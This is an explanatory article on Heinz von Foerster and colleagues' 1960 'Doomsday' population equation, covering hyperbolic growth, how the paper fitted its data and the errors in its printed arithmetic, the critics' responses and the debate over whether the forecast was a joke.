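# Von Foerster's 1960 doomsday equation and population-based singularity forecasts

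## What is hyperbolic growth, and who applied it to world population?

The doomsday equation is a formula for world population growth that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Doomsday* (1960), an article in the journal *Science*. All three worked in the department of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected estimates of world population at various dates since the time of Christ, found that a simple curve fit them closely, and extended it into the future. The curve became infinite late in 2026, and the article's title gave the day as Friday, 13 November. That day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

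The curve is a hyperbola, which differs from the more familiar exponential curve in how the growth rate behaves. The growth rate is the yearly change in a population divided by the population, expressed as a percentage. A village of 1,000 people that gains 10 in a year has a growth rate of 1%. If it later has 2,000 people and gains 20 a year, the yearly increase has doubled but the growth rate is still 1%.

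### Constant, falling and rising growth rates

In exponential growth the growth rate is constant, and so is the doubling time, the number of years a population takes to double. At 1% a year, the doubling time is about 70 years, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. The mathematician Sarah Hart gives the example of bacteria in *News just in* (2026). With warmth and unlimited nutrients, one bacterium becomes two, then four, then eight, and each doubling takes the same few hours.

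In logistic growth, the growth rate falls as the population gets larger and reaches zero at a ceiling. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who argued that growth must slow and stop as resources run out (Yakovenko 2025, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*). This was the standard model for animals in 1960. A denser population competes harder for food and is easier for predators to find. Von Foerster and colleagues acknowledged that the logistic curve fit fruit flies in milk bottles and bacterial colonies in petri dishes reasonably well.

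In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the population gets larger. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed this for humans, arguing that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may cope better with its environment. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population, so doubling the population doubles the rate.

Three imaginary villages show what follows. Each starts with 1,000 people and a growth rate of 1%.

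- In the exponential village the rate stays at 1%.
- In the logistic village the rate drops by a quarter of a percentage point for each further thousand people, so that it is 0.75% at 2,000 people and zero at 5,000.
- In the hyperbolic village the rate gains one percentage point for each further thousand, so that it is 2% at 2,000 people and 10% at 10,000.

After ten years the villages have 1,105, 1,104 and 1,111 people, which is too close to tell from a headcount which village is following which rule. Their populations diverge later. The figures below assume continuous compounding, and those for the exponential and logistic villages are rounded to the nearest ten.

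| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 1,650 | 1,590 | 2,000 |
| 75 | 2,120 | 1,950 | 4,000 |
| 90 | 2,460 | 2,180 | 10,000 |
| 99 | 2,690 | 2,310 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 2,720 | 2,330 | no finite value |
| 200 | 7,390 | 3,760 | – |

The last column can be worked out without calculus, one doubling at a time. As the hyperbolic village grows from 1,000 to 2,000 people, its growth rate rises from 1% to 2%. This doubling takes 50 years, compared with about 70 at a steady 1% and about 35 at a steady 2%. As the village grows from 2,000 to 4,000 people, the rate rises from 2% to 4%. At every stage, the rate is exactly twice what it was at the same stage of the previous doubling, so this doubling takes half as long, 25 years. The next two take 12.5 and 6.25 years.

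The village therefore completes its doublings in years 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 and so on. Each doubling takes half of the time remaining before year 100, so every doubling finishes before then. Because there is no last doubling, the population exceeds any given number before year 100. It passes a million about five weeks before the end of that period and a billion less than an hour before.

The exponential village also passes a billion, after roughly 1,380 years. But each doubling takes 70 years, so only a limited number fit before any given date, and the population on that date is finite. The logistic village never exceeds 5,000.

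A rising growth rate makes the population infinite on a particular date only if the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. They do when the growth rate is proportional to the population, as it very nearly is in the 1960 fit. If the doublings instead took 50 years, then 50/2, 50/3, 50/4 and so on, their sum would grow past any limit, and the population would grow ever faster without becoming infinite on any date.

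### How to recognise a hyperbola

The hyperbolic village follows a short formula:

N = C / (t0 − t)

Here N is the population, t is the current date and C is a constant. The formula becomes infinite at t0, the singularity date, which the 1960 paper calls "doomsday". The time left, u, is t0 − t. In the village, t0 is year 100 and C is 100,000, the starting population multiplied by the 100 years then left. With 50 years left, the formula gives 100,000 / 50, or 2,000 people, and with one year left it gives 100,000.

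Since N is a constant divided by the time left, the population doubles whenever the time left halves. The doubling time is therefore half the time left, or about 33 years in 1960 for a singularity date in late 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the 1960 formula's rounded doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

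The rule that each doubling takes half the time left until 2026 can be tested against Hart's estimates of world population: 1 billion in 1805, 2 billion in 1926, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022. In 1805, 221 years were left, so the next doubling should have taken about 110 years, and it took 121. In 1926, 100 years were left, so it should have taken 50, and it took 48. The agreement is good for so crude a rule. In 1974, 52 years were left, so the doubling should have taken 26 years, but it took 48. Exponential growth would produce two 48-year doublings in a row, and by then birth rates were falling and world population was dropping below the hyperbola.

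Plotting 1/N against the date applies the same test to more data. If N is C divided by the time left, then 1/N is the time left divided by C. The time left shrinks by one year every year, so the plot is a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at the singularity date. In the hyperbolic village, 1/N starts at 0.001, falls to 0.0005 in year 50 and 0.00025 in year 75, and reaches zero in year 100. For the exponential village, the plot is a curve that flattens as it falls and never reaches zero. For the logistic village, it levels off at 0.0002, which is one divided by the ceiling of 5,000.

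Hart's four dates are enough for a rough version of the plot. With population counted in billions, 1/N is 1 in 1805, 0.5 in 1926, 0.25 in 1974 and 0.125 in 2022. A straight line through the 1805 and 1974 points passes close to the 1926 point and reaches zero around 2030. It misses the 2022 point badly, since it implies a population of some 27 billion by then. Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, plotted the full series of estimates and also got a nearly straight line from about 1800 to 2000, pointing to 2030. After 2000, his data curve away above that line.

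Yakovenko writes that he knows of no demographic paper that plots population this way, though physicists commonly do it with quantities that shoot up near a critical temperature. Von Foerster and colleagues instead plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time left. Yakovenko points out that their graph is poorly suited to finding the singularity date, because the time left can't be calculated without first choosing a date to count down to. On a plot of 1/N, the date can be read off the axis.

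### What "singularity" means here

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving finite values. The expression 1/x has one at x = 0. The hyperbolic formula has one at t0, where the time left is zero and the formula requires dividing by zero. Von Foerster and colleagues used the word in this sense when they wrote of the "interesting singularity" around 2027. After the singularity date, the formula gives negative populations, which suggests that it does not apply there.

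The word "singularity" describes the formula. No population can be infinite, so even a hyperbola that has fitted the record well must stop fitting by its singularity date. It can stop fitting earlier, and world population was already well off the curve a generation before the date. The formula also does not predict what happens instead. A levelling-off, a slow decline and a catastrophe would all keep the population finite.

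In more recent writing about technology, "the singularity" usually means a hypothetical time when self-improving machines drive change faster than people can foresee or control. This idea doesn't require an equation or a quantity that becomes infinite. The 1960 paper doesn't discuss intelligent machines, and its singularity concerns only the number of people.

### Von Foerster and the worries of 1960

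Von Foerster (1911–2002) was a physicist who had turned to the study of self-regulating systems. He grew up in Vienna, took his doctorate in 1944 and joined the Illinois electrical engineering faculty in 1949, according to the short biography *Who was Heinz von Foerster?*. He soon began attending the Macy conferences in New York, where mathematicians such as Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann met anthropologists such as Margaret Mead to discuss feedback in living and social systems. He edited the proceedings, and the University of Illinois Archives credit him with suggesting that the meetings adopt "cybernetics", the title of Wiener's 1948 book, as their theme. Stuart Umpleby, who studied under him, defines cybernetics in the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* as "the science of communication and regulation". Its standard example is the thermostat, in which the temperature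 of a room switches the heater on or off and the heater changes the temperature. Hyperbolic growth is also a loop, but a runaway one, in which a larger population raises the growth rate and a higher growth rate enlarges the population. In 1958, two years before the *Science* article, von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois to work on such systems. Rocha (2026), who discussed the article with him, places it within this work in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Yakovenko takes the exact day in the *Science* article's title for a joke because von Foerster's birthday was 13 November.

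Population growth was already widely debated when the article appeared. The world had roughly 3 billion people in 1960, and Gibbs (2026) explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that better medicine, sanitation and food production had cut death rates in many countries while birth rates stayed high. The common fear was famine. It came from the English economist Thomas Malthus (1766–1834), who held that population can grow exponentially but that the food supply keeps it in check. Not everyone shared this fear. TIME's report on the article, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, noted that pessimists' predicted dates for the great hunger had all proved wrong, and that the United States had more crops than it could use. Von Foerster and colleagues divided the debaters into pessimists, who worried about exhausted resources and a poisoned biosphere, and optimists, who trusted technology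 to feed any number of people and saw the extra millions as more buyers of baby goods, more voters or more souls. The three engineers agreed with the optimists about food, because technology had kept up with population for about a hundred generations and they saw no reason for it to stop within the next three. They objected to the crowding, and wrote that their generation's great-great-grandchildren would have enough to eat but would be "squeezed to death".

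## How did the 1960 paper get from population records to a date?

Von Foerster and colleagues began with an equation for the growth rate that contained unknown constants. They solved it to get a formula for the population at any date, then looked for the constants, including the singularity date, that best matched the historical estimates.

### From constant growth to coalitions

They first imagined a population in what they called paradise, where food is unlimited, the environment holds no dangers and the members do not get in one another's way. Its future depends only on how many offspring an average member has each year and how long that member lives. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. Since neither changes, the growth rate is a constant, a0, and the population grows exponentially:

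dN/dt = a0 N

Here dN/dt is the yearly increase.

Outside paradise, biologists usually used the logistic model. In its simplest form, the growth rate, a, is a constant minus an amount proportional to N:

a = a0 − a1 N

The ceiling is at N = a0 / a1. In the logistic village, a0 is 1.25% and a1 is 0.25 percentage points per thousand people, so the ceiling is 5,000 people. Von Foerster and colleagues thought this model reasonable for most species. They saw strong evidence that the extra competition in a larger population outweighs the advantage of finding a mate more easily.

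They expected humans to differ because humans communicate, and they argued this using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Creatures that communicate poorly have to compete for limited food in something close to a zero-sum game, in which one player can gain only what another loses. Better communication lets creatures form coalitions, and if the links between them become strong enough, the whole population resembles "a single person playing a two-person game with nature as its opponent". Adding people may make the coalition more versatile, so that it suffers less from environmental dangers and can improve its living conditions. In that case the growth rate should rise with the population.

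As support, the three engineers mentioned the growth of social organisation throughout history, of cities in recent centuries and of mass communication in recent decades. They did not measure cooperation or trace how a larger coalition lowers the death rate. Explicit models of population and technology came later.

Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, raise a historical difficulty. Before 1500, the inhabitants of Central Asia, Tasmania, Hawaii and the Kalahari could not communicate with one another, so they could not have acted as a single player. Korotayev and Malkov answer that most of the world's people lived in a connected belt across North Africa and Eurasia, where crops, the plough, the wheel and ironworking spread from one society to the next. Tasmania, with about 4,000 people, made no difference to the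 world total. This answer preserves the idea that a larger population could benefit from more inventions, but it gives up much of the idea that people acted as a coalition, because ironworking can spread even between enemies.

To turn the argument into an equation, von Foerster and colleagues tentatively made the growth rate a power of the population:

a = a0 N^(1/k)

The constant k sets how strongly the growth rate responds to population. Doubling the population doubles the growth rate if k is 1, as in the hyperbolic village, but raises it by only 7% if k is 10. Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated both a0 and k from the population records.

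The singularity comes from the engineers' decision to use a power of N for the growth rate, a choice that only the data could justify. The coalition argument implies only that the growth rate rises with population, and many rising functions never produce an infinite population. For instance, if each doubling of the population added the same amount to the growth rate, the doubling times would shrink too slowly to produce a singularity. With a power of N, the doubling times have a finite sum for any positive k, so the population becomes infinite at a finite date.

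### Solving the equation

The yearly increase is the growth rate multiplied by the population, so the equation becomes:

dN/dt = a0 N^(1 + 1/k)

A teaching page from MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, calls this the coalition model and solves it by separating the variables, which means collecting everything that involves N on one side and everything that involves time on the other:

N^−(1 + 1/k) dN = a0 dt

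Integrating both sides shows that the quantity k N^(−1/k) falls by exactly a0 every year. When k is 1, this quantity is simply 1/N, which is why 1/N plots as a straight line for a hyperbola. A positive quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year must reach zero on a definite date. It can only be zero if N is infinite, so that date is t0. Before then:

k N^(−1/k) = a0 (t0 − t)

Writing u for the time left and rearranging for N gives the formula that von Foerster and colleagues fitted:

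N = K / u^k, where K = (k / a0)^k

The formula has three constants.

- t0 is the singularity date. Changing it moves the whole curve earlier or later.
- K sets the size of the population. It equals the number of people that the formula gives when exactly one year is left.
- k sets how steeply the population rises as the time left shrinks. When k is 1, halving the time left doubles the population. When k is 2, halving it quadruples the population.

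The growth rate at any date is k / u, where u is the time left until the predicted date. With k near 1, the rate is about 1% a year when 100 years are left and 10% a year when ten are left. The doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k)) u, which equals half the time left if k is exactly 1.

### The data and the fit

Von Foerster and colleagues searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They wanted world totals because migration and local disasters disturb the figures for a single region. Their references include the demographers Alexander Carr-Saunders and Walter Willcox, the League of Nations, the United Nations, two encyclopaedias, the *World Almanac* and a 1906 *Harper's Book of Facts*. Reference books often copy such figures from one another, so the engineers dropped the estimates they suspected of being copies to avoid giving one scholar's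 guess extra weight. They also left the 1958 figure out of the calculations, according to an endnote.

They fitted the formula by least squares. This method takes the difference between each estimate and the curve, squares it, adds up the squares, and searches for the constants that make the sum as small as possible. They obtained:

- t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

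The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, measured as the root mean square deviation. That is a close fit for a formula with three constants, given that the records span nearly two thousand years, during which the population grew almost thirtyfold.

The most interesting of the three results is the value of k. The engineers had introduced the growth rate as a "weak function" of population, but the fitted k of 0.990 implies a strong dependence, in which doubling the population slightly more than doubles the growth rate. They had not assumed a simple hyperbola, for which k would equal 1, but the fitted value was within about 1% of that.

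For example, at the start of 1960, 66.87 years were left until the doomsday date. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.990 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.79 billion. The actual population was roughly 3 billion, so the formula was about 7% low. The table gives the formula's values at the start of other years.

| Year | Time left (years) | Population | Growth rate | Doubling time |
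|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,027 | 95 million | 0.05% | 1,021 years |
| 800 | 1,227 | 157 million | 0.08% | 618 years |
| 1600 | 427 | 446 million | 0.23% | 215 years |
| 1800 | 227 | 833 million | 0.44% | 114 years |
| 1900 | 127 | 1.48 billion | 0.78% | 64 years |
| 1960 | 67 | 2.79 billion | 1.48% | 34 years |
| 2000 | 27 | 6.89 billion | 3.7% | 14 years |
| 2026 | 0.87 | 205 billion | 114% | 5 months |

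The engineers also ran the formula backwards, "deriving some fun" from it. It gave a population of about 200,000 a million years ago, and a population of one, a hypothetical Adam, about 200 billion years ago. Astronomers in 1960 put the age of the universe at about 24 billion years. The engineers expected the formula to fail in the remote past, because its assumption that people communicate would lose its meaning there.

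### Errors in the printed arithmetic

Two of the numbers von Foerster and colleagues printed do not follow from their equations. Neither affects the singularity date, but both can mislead anyone who uses them.

The 1960 paper gives the wrong multiplier for the doubling time. With k at 0.990, its general formula makes the doubling time 0.50 times the time left until the predicted date, but the printed figure is 0.445. For 1960, the correct multiplier gives a doubling time of about 34 years, and the printed one gives about 30. The fitted curve confirms the longer time, since it rises by only about 80% in the 30 years after 1960. No simple slip seems to produce 0.445. The wrong multiplier is probably the source of the doubling time of about 30 years that Shendruk quoted for 1960.

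The other is a0, which they printed as 5.5 × 10^−12. Their equation for K can be rearranged to give a0 = k / K^(1/k), and the fitted values then make a0 about 4.3 × 10^−12. Dividing k by K without the exponent 1/k gives the printed number. The exponent is only 1.01, but K is so large, at 179 billion, that raising it to that power makes it 30% larger.

Because of the error in a0, putting the printed value and the formula's 1960 population of 2.79 billion back into the growth equation gives a growth rate of 1.9% instead of 1.5%, and a singularity around 2012 instead of 2026. Korotayev and Malkov repeat the printed value when they describe the 1960 model, but their own calculations do not depend on it.

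The backward extrapolation contains a smaller discrepancy. The engineers put the population 12 million years ago at no more than about 15,000, joking that it consisted of the "Abominable Coal Men" of Tuscany, a reference to the fossil ape *Oreopithecus*. The fitted formula gives nearly 18,000. A simple hyperbola, with k set to exactly 1, gives 15,000, so they may have used that as a shortcut.

### From 2026.87 to Friday the 13th

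The fit produced a decimal year, which von Foerster and colleagues rounded to 2027 in the body of the article. A specific day appears only in the title.

Taken literally, 0.87 of a year is 317.55 days, which falls on the afternoon of Saturday, 14 November 2026. But a figure rounded to two decimal places could stand for anything from 0.865 to 0.875, which gives a range of 12 to 16 November. That range includes Friday, 13 November, von Foerster's 115th birthday.

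Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that the day was a joke and that "the science doesn't support that at all". He pointed to the error of plus or minus 5.5 years printed beside the date. This gives a range from May 2021 to May 2032, about 4,000 days, and the fit gives almost no reason to prefer one day to the next. Of the eleven 13 Novembers in that range, only the one in 2026 is a Friday.

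The joke suited von Foerster, who had performed magic in his youth. His former student Umpleby told the University of Illinois Alumni Association that von Foerster lectured in the same style, leading listeners in one direction and then reaching a different conclusion.

### How firm was the date?

Von Foerster and colleagues defended the date with a historical thought experiment. They wrote that with their formula and the population evidence of his time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, the error was about ten years. The sequence suggests that population evidence had pointed to the same date for over a thousand years and that only the precision had improved.

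They described the calculations as simple but did not print them. A rough version is possible if k is exactly 1, because then the population multiplied by the time left is always the same number. Two population estimates are enough to find the date:

time left at the later date = years between the dates × earlier population / increase in population

The hyperbolic village had 1,000 people in year 0 and 2,000 in year 50. The rule gives 50 × 1,000 / 1,000, or 50 years left, which correctly puts the singularity in year 100.

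For Charlemagne, who became emperor in 800, the fitted curve gives 95 million people in year 0 and 157 million in 800. The rule then gives 1,226 years left and a singularity in 2026, as expected when both numbers come from the curve. If his estimate for 800 had been 7% too high, the size of the typical deviation in the 1960 fit, he would have predicted 1841, and if it had been 7% too low, he would have predicted 2290. An error of up to 300 years is therefore about right for a ruler who knew the world's population to within 7%. Charlemagne's estimate would probably have been less accurate than that, since he did not know that the Americas existed.

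The claims about Elizabeth and Napoleon can be tested against modern population reconstructions instead of the 1960 curve. Yakovenko fitted population estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards and found that one curve describes them well until about 1700 and a much faster-growing one does afterwards. The earlier curve gives roughly 190 million people in year 0 and 540 million in 1600. From those two numbers, Elizabeth's mathematicians would have predicted a singularity around 2470, more than 440 years late instead of 110. Yakovenko's full curve for the period before 1700, which starts almost exponential and gradually turns hyperbolic, reaches infinity even later, in 3130.

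A forecast made in Napoleon's time would have put doomsday too early. Yakovenko's reconstruction gives a world population of 580 million in 1693, and the population reached 1 billion in about 1805. Two-point estimates are crude, but these figures give a doomsday date of 1960, the year the *Science* article appeared and 67 years before the date it predicted.

Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the heavy use of fossil fuels. If he is right, people who lived before then had no evidence of the growth that would produce a date near 2026. His result also weakens the claim that the hyperbola describes two millennia, because the date in the 2020s comes mainly from the last two and a half centuries before 1960. *Hominid evolution* (2010) likewise attributes the early date to fine tuning on the statistics of von Foerster's own time. Unlike Yakovenko's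 account, it keeps a single hyperbola for the whole human past, with a somewhat later singularity that fits the medieval and earlier figures better.

The ancient estimates were weak. The 1960 curve gives half as many people in year 0 as Yakovenko's. The engineers' own estimate for the time of Christ was probably no higher than 150 million, because with 24 points and a root mean square deviation of 7%, no single estimate can lie much more than a third away from the curve. An estimate near 190 million would have pushed the deviation above 7%.

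Even the modern population estimates are consistent with a range of dates. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that the data would form a straight line on their logarithmic graph only if they had the right singularity date. In practice, several dates give nearly straight lines with different slopes. Yakovenko cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who later used data up to 2000 and found best values of k of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for assumed singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. A later date therefore goes with a larger k, and scattered data do not distinguish sharply between the combinations. Yakovenko considers all three values close enough to 1 to support a simple hyperbola, but finding the date then requires fitting that hyperbola with k fixed at 1.

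The engineers also argued that they barely needed to extrapolate. Their last observation was for 1958, 69 years before the singularity, a distance they gave as "only 4 percent". Dividing 69 by 1958 gives 3.5%, but this percentage depends on where the calendar starts. If years are counted from the traditional founding of Rome in 753 BCE, the figure is 2.5%.

On the fitted curve, the population doubled fewer than five times between year 0 and 1958, but it would have to double infinitely many times between 1958 and the singularity. The engineers' graph has the same property because it shows the years left until the singularity on a logarithmic axis, which has no zero. The observations run from 2,027 years left to 69, a factor of 29. Reaching one year left would mean covering a further factor of 69, and the singularity itself lies infinitely far along the axis.

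The growth the formula predicts for those last years is also biologically impossible. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. With ten years left, the formula's growth rate is 9.9%, so even if nobody died, the world would need about one birth a year for every ten people. With one year left, it would need about one birth per person, or two for every woman and girl alive.

The error of plus or minus 5.5 years does not allow for any of this. Least squares calculates such an error from the scatter of the estimates around the best curve. Von Foerster and colleagues did not explain which measure of error they used, but its size is plausible, since a 7% error in the 69 years left is about five years. It indicates how far the fitted date might be off if population really follows K / u^k and the estimates differ from that curve only by independent random errors. The errors would not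 be independent if several ancient estimates shared a mistake, and population would stop following the curve if the way people have children changed. The scatter in the old records cannot show how likely such a change is.

Using different data can move the date by more than the 1960 paper's stated error. When Korotayev and Malkov fitted a simple hyperbola to another set of estimates, for the years 1 to 1973, they got 2014, almost 13 years earlier than the paper's date. The forecast also depended on a larger condition, stated in the 1960 paper's subtitle: population would approach infinity on that paper's date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

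## Was the forecast meant seriously, and how did its first critics answer it?

Readers have disagreed since 1960 about whether the article by von Foerster and colleagues is a forecast, a warning or a joke. Parts of it read as an unconditional prediction, despite the "if" in its subtitle. They wrote, for example, that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". But the day they chose was von Foerster's birthday, and they spent the last page explaining how to prevent doomsday.

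### The "peoplo-stat"

The engineers began their closing argument by agreeing with the optimists about food, a position they called the principle of "adequate technology". They inferred this principle from their curve. Population estimates had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions over two thousand years, so either technology had always kept up with population or population had always grown to match technology.

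The inference is weak. World population can grow smoothly despite many local famines, and for most of those two thousand years it took centuries to double. On the fitted curve, the doubling time would have shrunk from decades to years to days over the next three generations.

The engineers expected people to be crushed rather than to starve, but the crushing also comes very late on the curve. Their graph used a land area of 52.7 million square miles. One year before the singularity, the formula gives about 3,400 people per square mile, roughly the density of Bangladesh today. It reaches one person per square metre of land about eleven hours before the singularity.

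Von Foerster and his fellow engineers accused both camps of relying on Malthus. They called the pessimists "Malthusians by profession" and the optimists "Malthusians at heart", because the optimists hoped that something would eventually stop the growth. Von Foerster's group saw no need to wait for famine or any other outside check. They argued that people now shaped most of their own environment, so they could regulate their own numbers too. The group called the mechanism for doing this a "peoplo-stat", by analogy with the thermostat.

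A peoplo-stat would hold the world at a chosen population. The engineers thought the choice of level mattered less than finding a way to keep the population constant, which requires births to equal deaths. If people live for 50 years on average, about one in fifty dies each year, so 20 births a year are needed for every 1,000 people. Life spans were getting longer and nobody wanted to shorten them, so the peoplo-stat would have to control births. The engineers estimated that the birth rate had to fall to about half its 1960 level, which they equated with an average family of "just a little above two children", close to what demographers call replacement fertility. They warned that delay would make the task harder because the gap between birth and death rates was widening.

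Halving the birth rate is not quite the same as moving to two-child families. Growth would stop at once if the birth rate fell to the death rate, but it would continue for decades if every couple switched to two children, because a growing population contains many young people who haven't yet had their children. The engineers' model leaves out age, so it can't show this delay.

They listed methods that others had suggested: legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and an end to tax deductions for children. They also mentioned space travel, and regretted that the travellers could not have a re-entry permit. They did not choose among these methods, and admitted that a peoplo-stat would be "extraordinarily difficult" to establish.

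The article as a whole makes a conditional argument. If population keeps growing as it has, it will approach infinity around 2027, so people should slow its growth. Anyone who accepted this argument would try to keep the forecast from coming true. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut the engineers asked for, although no world authority ever imposed it.

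### The press and the public

The *New York Times* covered the article on 4 November 1960, the date of the *Science* issue that carried it. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reproduces much of a recent news report from *Science*, quotes the newspaper's opening: "A physicist has put a definite date on Doomsday". The *Times* also reported that von Foerster had looked for an appropriate date near the middle of the possible range and found a convenient Friday the thirteenth, so readers of the story knew from the start that he had picked the day for effect.

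TIME reported that von Foerster did not really believe that the population would fill the universe in 66 years, and that he was using the equation to draw attention to a real problem. For the forecast to come true, the magazine said, people would have to avoid a large disaster such as nuclear war, set up a cooperative world society, find an unlimited food supply and keep multiplying ever faster.

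Other coverage dropped the conditions, as in the Science News headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). The cartoonist Walt Kelly covered the subject in his satirical newspaper strip *Pogo*, and Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists three of the cartoons. A tenth-grade student in Honolulu also drew a cartoon about it, which is among von Foerster's papers in the University of Illinois Archives.

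The historian Alan MacEachern worked through those papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), an essay about the article. He writes that von Foerster enjoyed the attention and joked to the editor of *Science* that he was the one being "squeezed to death by the flood of responses".

### The demographers' objections

*Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961. The first, on 24 March, came from J. S. Robertson, V. P. Bond, E. P. Cronkite, W. E. Hutton, W. E. Howland and M. Shinbrot, and was printed with a reply from von Foerster and colleagues.

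The best-known critic was Ansley Coale, a demographer at Princeton. As Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* recounts, Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most demographers took the article for a joke and that its theory could not withstand scrutiny. The engineers answered that their equation illustrated the general point that fertility and mortality might be enough to describe fruit flies, but not human beings. They added that if Coale was still confused, he should ask a physicist to help him with the equations.

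This reply is wrong as arithmetic, because the world's population changes only through births and deaths, whether its members are people or flies. The engineers' own growth rate is a birth rate minus a death rate. Their reply makes more sense as a claim about causes. Demographers of the time usually projected a population by assuming future birth and death rates for each age group. The engineers claimed that these rates depend on the size of the population itself, because larger populations cooperate and invent more. That idea deserved a serious answer, and later researchers built models on it.

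But the reply did not support the date. Even if larger populations had grown faster for two thousand years, Coale could still ask why they should go on doing so at 5 billion or 50 billion. The only answer in the 1960 article was the closeness of the fit, so his objection stands on this point.

Both sides were sharp partly because the dispute was over professional territory. Slashdot describes the demographers as annoyed by what they saw as a provocation by outsiders. *Environmental Malthusianism and demography* (Merchant, 2022) describes a longer-running antagonism between demography and the idea that population growth is a main cause of environmental damage, so that protecting the environment requires fewer people. The three engineers did not really belong to either side, since they rejected the pessimists' forecasts of famine, but demographers could easily have seen them as another group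 of alarmed scientists from outside the field.

#### The nine-month limit

One simple objection was that the formula's doubling time shrinks towards zero, but a population could never double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop.

The objection is correct, and it rules out an infinite population on any date, but it weakens the warning much less. In May 2025, about a year and a half before doomsday, the fitted curve gives a population of about 120 billion and a doubling time that has fallen to nine months. If the population had then kept doubling every nine months, it would have reached one person per square metre of land around 2033.

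A stricter limit is one birth a year for each woman of childbearing age. If these women make up a quarter of the population and nobody dies, the growth rate can't exceed 25% a year. The curve passes that rate late in 2022, when the population would be about 46 billion. Steady 25% growth from then on would fill the land to the same density around 2055. Von Foerster and his co-authors could fairly have answered that biology would delay the crowding by a few years or decades but not prevent it. Gestation has no bearing on the more damaging question, which was whether population would stay on the curve long enough to reach any biological limit.

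#### Dorn's prediction

Harold Dorn, a public health expert, dismissed the article in *Science* in 1962. He wrote that the comments already published made extensive discussion unnecessary. Slashdot quotes him as predicting that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

In April 1962, the engineers returned to the subject in *Science* with a piece that Umpleby lists as *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. A projection works out what would happen under stated assumptions, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The subtitle of the 1960 article describes a projection. Later events could not refute it, because its assumption that population would keep growing as it had did not hold.

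If the equation was only a projection, as that defence holds, it gives nobody a reason to expect anything in 2026. But the engineers had claimed more. They had given doomsday a margin of ten years and boasted that Charlemagne could have foreseen it. Dorn was entitled to judge those claims as a forecast. He was right that it would fail but wrong about how soon, since the curve stayed fairly accurate for about three decades.

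In 2026 Cohen, the mathematical biologist who calls the date a joke, made a related criticism, telling Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, which has no term for such a choice, but unfair to the article as a whole, which ends with a call for smaller families. The engineers' narrower mistake was to think that a lower birth rate would need a control mechanism that would be very hard to build, and to give little thought to the possibility that couples would want fewer children anyway.

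### What did von Foerster intend?

Nobody who has written about the article from personal acquaintance or archival work thinks von Foerster expected an infinite population. MacEachern told Gibbs that he doesn't think the three engineers "genuinely believed humanity would end this 13 November". Cohen's point about the birthday explains the exact day but leaves the article's purpose open, because someone can attach a joke date to a serious model. MacEachern mentions three possible purposes: a dire warning about population, a satire of the population fears of the time, and a mathematical parlour trick.

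Von Foerster did little to help readers decide whether he meant the forecast seriously. According to MacEachern, he never indicated in print that he might be joking, a habit MacEachern connects with his training as a magician. Von Foerster defended the article vigorously in *Science* and then never wrote about human demography again.

Von Foerster's papers show that he and his co-authors worked on the comic effect. In a draft, humanity would "choke" to death on 13 November 2026, and they later changed this to "squeezed". MacEachern finds the second version clearer and funnier. It also suits the argument better, since choking suggests bad air and they were worried about crowding. The revision is good evidence that they wanted to amuse people, but not that they thought the problem imaginary.

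Another episode suggests that von Foerster took criticism of the article seriously. *Science* sent him a letter it was about to publish so that he could respond. He took the letter for an attack and wrote a withering rebuttal. At the last moment he learned that the letter was a joke, and he had to rewrite his reply in a hurry. Although a hoaxer might also have written an angry rebuttal, he would have been looking out for other people's jokes, and von Foerster missed this one. More likely, he cared about the argument and expected demographers to attack it.

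#### The letter from Nova Scotia

If the article was a warning, it was vague. In 1960, people who worried about population growth disagreed about what to do. Some wanted reproductive rights and better birth control for everyone. Others, who focused mostly on poorer countries and whose arguments often had racial undertones, favoured harsh measures such as licences to have children or an end to foreign aid. MacEachern asks which approach the engineers had in mind when they proposed the peoplo-stat.

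The measures they listed rely mostly on pressure, such as taxes and legislation that penalise people for having children. None of them would have helped anyone avoid an unwanted pregnancy.

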